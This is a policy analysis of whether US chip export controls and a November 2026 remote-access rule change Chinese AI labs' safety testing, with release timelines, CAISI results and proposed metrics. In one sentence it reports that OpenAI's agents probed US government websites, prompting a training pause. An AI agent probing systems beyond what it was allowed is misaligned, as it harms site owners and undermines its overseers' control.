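Two events in 2026 show large American labs changing their safety practices for reasons other than chips. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause development with a promise only to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and one of the institute's experts thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

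These companies have the best supply of chips in the world, so competition can weaken a safety promise even without a chip shortage. A promise to pause is separate from testing, though, and the institute still praised Anthropic's evaluations. The retreat suggests that a Chinese lab with more chips could still be reluctant to delay a launch, but it doesn't show whether that lab would run more tests.

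OpenAI, by contrast, paused the training of its latest models in September 2026 after its agents had probed US government websites (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). It had enough chips to continue, but it stopped because its models had caused visible trouble and it wanted better safeguards first. A similar incident at a Chinese lab might change its testing more than a delivery of H200s would.

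### Before and after changes in supply

Comparisons between companies always mix compute with law, money and culture. Following one company through changes in supply avoids some of this, because its managers and its business model mostly stay the same. The record for 2025 and 2026 looks like this:

| Period | Chip supply | What is known about releases and safety |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | H20s on sale | DeepSeek releases R1 and publishes no safety report until September |
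| April to July 2025 | H20 sales halted | DeepSeek releases R1-0528 |
| July to December 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | DeepSeek publishes R1's safety report, then releases V3.2 with no documented safety testing |
| January to July 2026 | H200s licensed, hardly any delivered | DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 come out without severe-risk results from their developers |
| By November 2026 | About 10,000 H200s each for several large internet companies | Too early to link any release to these chips |

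R1's safety report appeared two months after the US government reversed the H20 ban. The timing is weak evidence that DeepSeek tests more when it has more chips, because the report covered an old model and the reviewers at *Nature* are a more likely reason for it. DeepSeek then released V3.2 without documented tests while H20 sales were still legal.

CAISI's tests of three DeepSeek models allow a slightly better comparison. DeepSeek released R1 before the ban, R1-0528 in late May, during the ban, and V3.1 in August, after the reversal. CAISI found R1-0528 the most secure of the three, but it should have been the least secure if losing access to new H20s had quickly reduced safety work. The result only slightly weakens the shortage explanation, because the tests cover just three models from one lab and DeepSeek probably did much of the work on V3.1 while the ban was in force.

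The ban was also a small shock. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s to China by April 2025. If it had sold them at a steady rate over about 15 months, three months without sales would have held back 300,000 chips, or

300,000 × 0.15 = 45,000 H100e.

The loss equals 1.6% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria estimated for China in spring 2026, or about 3% if the total in mid-2025 was half as large. The loss mattered more for inference. Labs kept all the H20s they already had, so their capacity still grew, but more slowly.

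Secret stockpiles make the timing even less certain. A ban in April 2025 might not affect work at a company with a reserve like Tencent's until 2026, while a start-up that rents its chips by the month could be affected within weeks. An outsider who doesn't know the size of a lab's stockpile can't tell which releases to compare as before and after the ban's effects.

Chinese rules changed during the same period. The national content-safety standard took effect in November 2025, between the return of the H20 and the first H200 licences. If DeepSeek tested V4 more thoroughly for banned content than R1, the standard would be the obvious reason. The draft export rules of October 2026 may have hurried some launches just as the large internet companies received their first sizeable deliveries of H200s.

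The safety index doesn't help much with this. Between the two editions, DeepSeek fell from D to F, even though it had apparently obtained thousands of Blackwells. Zhipu fell from D to D−, and Alibaba stayed at D−. But the institute had added two indicators and a new expert, and its evidence ended before most of the H200s arrived.

Any harm from chip controls would also be hard to detect in published results. Chinese labs published almost no severe-risk results when they had more chips, so that number can hardly fall when they have fewer. A shortage might halve the hours a lab spends on private tests without changing the public record.

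### What the November 2026 rule could reveal

The rule on remote access offers a better opportunity for comparison than the H20 ban, because labs could lose compute they already use when the grace period ends in mid-February 2027. Moving elsewhere won't be easy, since the limit applies worldwide and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the countries where chip deliveries themselves now generally need a licence.

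The rule should also affect some labs much more than others. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rely heavily on offshore compute. DeepSeek seems to work mainly from data centres in China, and Zhipu's customers run most of its models on their own machines. A researcher could compare the change in testing at the two kinds of lab. Suppose the labs that rely on offshore compute cut their severe-risk testing by 40%, from 20,000 to 12,000 H100-hours per release, while the others cut theirs by 10%, from 10,000 to 9,000. The 10% cut could come from anything that affected all Chinese labs, such as a new regulation. The other 30 percentage points would be a reasonable first estimate of the rule's effect.

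With only seven main labs, chance could easily produce or hide such a pattern. There are 35 ways to pick three labs out of seven, so if the rule did nothing, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would still show the three largest falls about 3% of the time. That result would be fairly convincing evidence. If another lab had the third-largest fall and one of these three had the fourth-largest, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance would be about 6%. Several releases per lab would make each lab's estimate more precise, but there would still be only seven labs.

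Some of the labs may be hard to classify. Moonshot, for instance, belongs with the exposed labs only if it used servers in Thailand, as the White House's technology adviser claimed. The rule could also affect start-ups that never rented chips abroad, if Alibaba and ByteDance take back the chips they rent out. The most exposed companies are also the richest. If their testing didn't change, that might be because they had enough other chips, and the result would be weak evidence about a start-up whose servers are already fully used.

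The period before November 2026 is also an imperfect baseline, because cautious suppliers may already have turned Chinese labs away. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS now claims it has been illegal since 2023 to send chips abroad to serve Chinese companies remotely. Licences will make the effect harder still to measure, since BIS will decide on applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But if BIS approves some labs and refuses others, comparing them could help show the effect, provided that BIS doesn't favour the more careful ones.

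American labs would make a poor comparison group because US policy may change their safety practices too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and that three bills in Congress would create a federal testing regime. If American labs test more in 2027, Chinese labs will seem to fall behind even if they test as much as before.

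### Measurements that would have to start now

The most useful measurements are the ones that nobody can reconstruct later. For each release, a lab's safety team would need to record:

- how many chip-hours it asked for and received;
- how many attempts it made at each test, and with what token limit;
- how many days it had between the end of training and the launch; and
- whether it dropped or postponed a test, and why.

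Labs would have to record their testing as it happened, because a Chinese company that wants the controls lifted has a commercial reason to claim in 2028 that it tested a great deal in 2026. A record made before the mid-February deadline would be much more credible. An independent Chinese organisation such as Concordia AI might persuade labs to share their testing figures if it published only totals and percentage changes, though a lab might still worry about revealing how many chips it has.

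Labs can disclose this kind of information. One question in the transparency index is how a company divides its compute among the teams that build and release a model. DeepSeek got the point for that question, while OpenAI and Anthropic got none of the nine points for compute. The question doesn't include a separate figure for safety work, but adding one would be a small change.

Researchers also need to know how much offshore compute each lab loses. Under the new rule, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records would help, but officials are unlikely to publish them. Malaysia may provide more accessible data. Its trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard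 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A sharp fall in power use at a site that served ByteDance would suggest that the rule was working.

Outside testers can measure the models themselves. Closed models are more urgent to test because ByteDance or Alibaba can change or withdraw one at any time, whereas DeepSeek V4 has open weights, so testers can download it in 2028 and test it alongside its successors. Testers should use the same questions, jailbreaks and token limits on each new model, and send more requests than usual. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 80 requests per model. CAISI used 30 in its cyber test of GLM-5.2.

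The first models released after the rule will provide little evidence of its effects, because labs trained them on chips they rented earlier. Training a flagship model takes two to three months, and experiments and testing take longer. A model developed entirely after the mid-February deadline will probably not appear before summer 2027.
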